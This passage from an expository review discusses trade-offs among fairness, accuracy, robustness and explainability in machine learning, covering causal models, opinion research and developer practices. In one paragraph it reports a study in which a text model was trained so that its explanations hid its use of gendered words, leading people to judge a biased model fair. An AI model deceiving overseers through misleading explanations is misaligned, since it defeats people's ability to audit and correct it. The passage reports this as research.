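The causal model's lead in accuracy is misleading because it received the hospital as a variable, while the other methods had to infer it from the equipment traces. A model with access to every variable, including the hospital, could match the causal model by ignoring the variables the causal model leaves out. It could probably do better, because age and insurance affect readmission in the simulation. The result therefore doesn't show that developers can remove unfair influences without losing accuracy.

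The fairness comparison has a similar problem. Binkyte and colleagues measured fairness by how much a prediction changes when only the patient's insurance changes. The causal model gets a perfect score because it doesn't use insurance, but it can still be far from demographic parity. One age group's laboratory measurement is 0.8 higher on average, and each unit adds 1.5 to the quantity that determines readmission, so this legitimate influence alone creates a difference of 1.2 in that quantity between the age groups. The fairness penalty was meant to remove this difference, while the causal model kept it. At least some of the causal model's accuracy advantage over the penalty may come from meeting a less demanding standard of equality.

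The explainability score was the share of variation in predictions that came from the laboratory results and the hospital. The causal model uses only these, so it always scores 100%. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a sound test would require studies with people. They also acknowledge that they tried only one causal structure, with one set of numbers, and that the causal model was given the structure in advance. A real hospital would have to work out the structure itself, and a mistake could lead it to remove the wrong variables.

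### Conflicts that causal knowledge cannot remove

Causal knowledge helps most when a model relies on a misleading or objectionable variable that developers can separate from the useful ones, but many of the proved conflicts have other sources. In the loan example with one threshold, the bank had no misleading variable to remove, yet equal error rates still conflicted with resistance to attack. Knowing what causes repayment also doesn't remove the chance events that make some people's outcomes harder to predict, so the lowest achievable error rate may still differ between groups.

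Binkyte and colleagues resolve part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness by redefining accuracy as how well a model predicts after conditions change, instead of how well it predicts on data like its training data. This definition makes sense for a bank that expects a recession. But a model that ignores a temporary pattern may still make more mistakes on this year's applicants, and the bank has to decide whether to accept those mistakes.

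Some tensions may have no solution. People can agree that age affects health in a certain way and still disagree about whether a hospital should use that information. A causal diagram makes the disagreement easier to see, but someone still has to decide which influences are fair.

### What people prefer and what they notice

Opinion research can help with decisions like these, but it can't establish that a trade-off exists. Binkyte and colleagues write that better predictions frequently make models harder to interpret. One of the two works they cite for this claim is a 2021 report by van der Veer and colleagues on two citizens' juries that considered accuracy and explainability. A jury can decide which goal it would put first if it had to choose, but whether developers have to choose is a technical question. Rudin's comparisons suggest that for many datasets they don't.

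People also disagree about what is fair, as Dodge and colleagues found when they asked about the use of race. The lenders described in Black and colleagues' interviews differed in how much performance they would give up for a fairer model.

Explanations can mislead people about whether a model meets their standards. Ferry and colleagues describe a user study in which misleading explanations increased people's trust in a complex model. In another study, researchers trained a text model to appear to give little attention to certain words, such as gendered ones, while still using them. This misled participants into thinking the biased model was fair. A survey of people who have seen only a model's explanations may therefore measure how persuasive the explanations are.

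### Advice for developers

Cresswell advises developers to list the relevant goals before they build a model, and to work with its users and the people it will affect to rank those goals. They should choose a measure for each goal and automate the tests. Before adding a technique, they should consider which other goals it might harm and how badly. After adding it, they should measure its effect on every goal and use the ranking to settle any conflicts.

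Cresswell reports no test of this procedure, such as a comparison of teams that did and didn't follow it. Other experiments do support measuring every goal. For instance, a developer who checked only accuracy and demographic parity would have missed the reversed gap in true positive rates that Rivas and Frank found.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that measures five goals after each of 20 changes can expect about five false alarms at the usual 5% significance level. It should therefore repeat any test that gives a surprising result, using fresh data.

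A ranking of goals doesn't show how much of one to give up for another. If a bank puts fairness first and follows its ranking strictly, it must accept any loss of robustness, however large, to narrow a fairness gap by a hundredth of a percentage point. Sanderson and colleagues warn against resolving tensions by letting one goal dominate. The bank could instead set a minimum standard for fairness, such as a gap of less than three percentage points, and choose the most robust model that meets it.

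*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys ways to choose among models of similar accuracy, including methods that can prove no better model exists within a given class.

If a bank uses ordinary training and fails to find a model that is accurate, fair and readable, it can't tell whether no such model exists or the training missed one. An exact search can settle this for a particular hypothesis class, dataset and set of requirements. Such searches are still difficult for large models and datasets, but they have become much more practical. Since the early 2000s, better algorithms and hardware have made the solvers for one widely used type of problem between a thousand and a million times faster.
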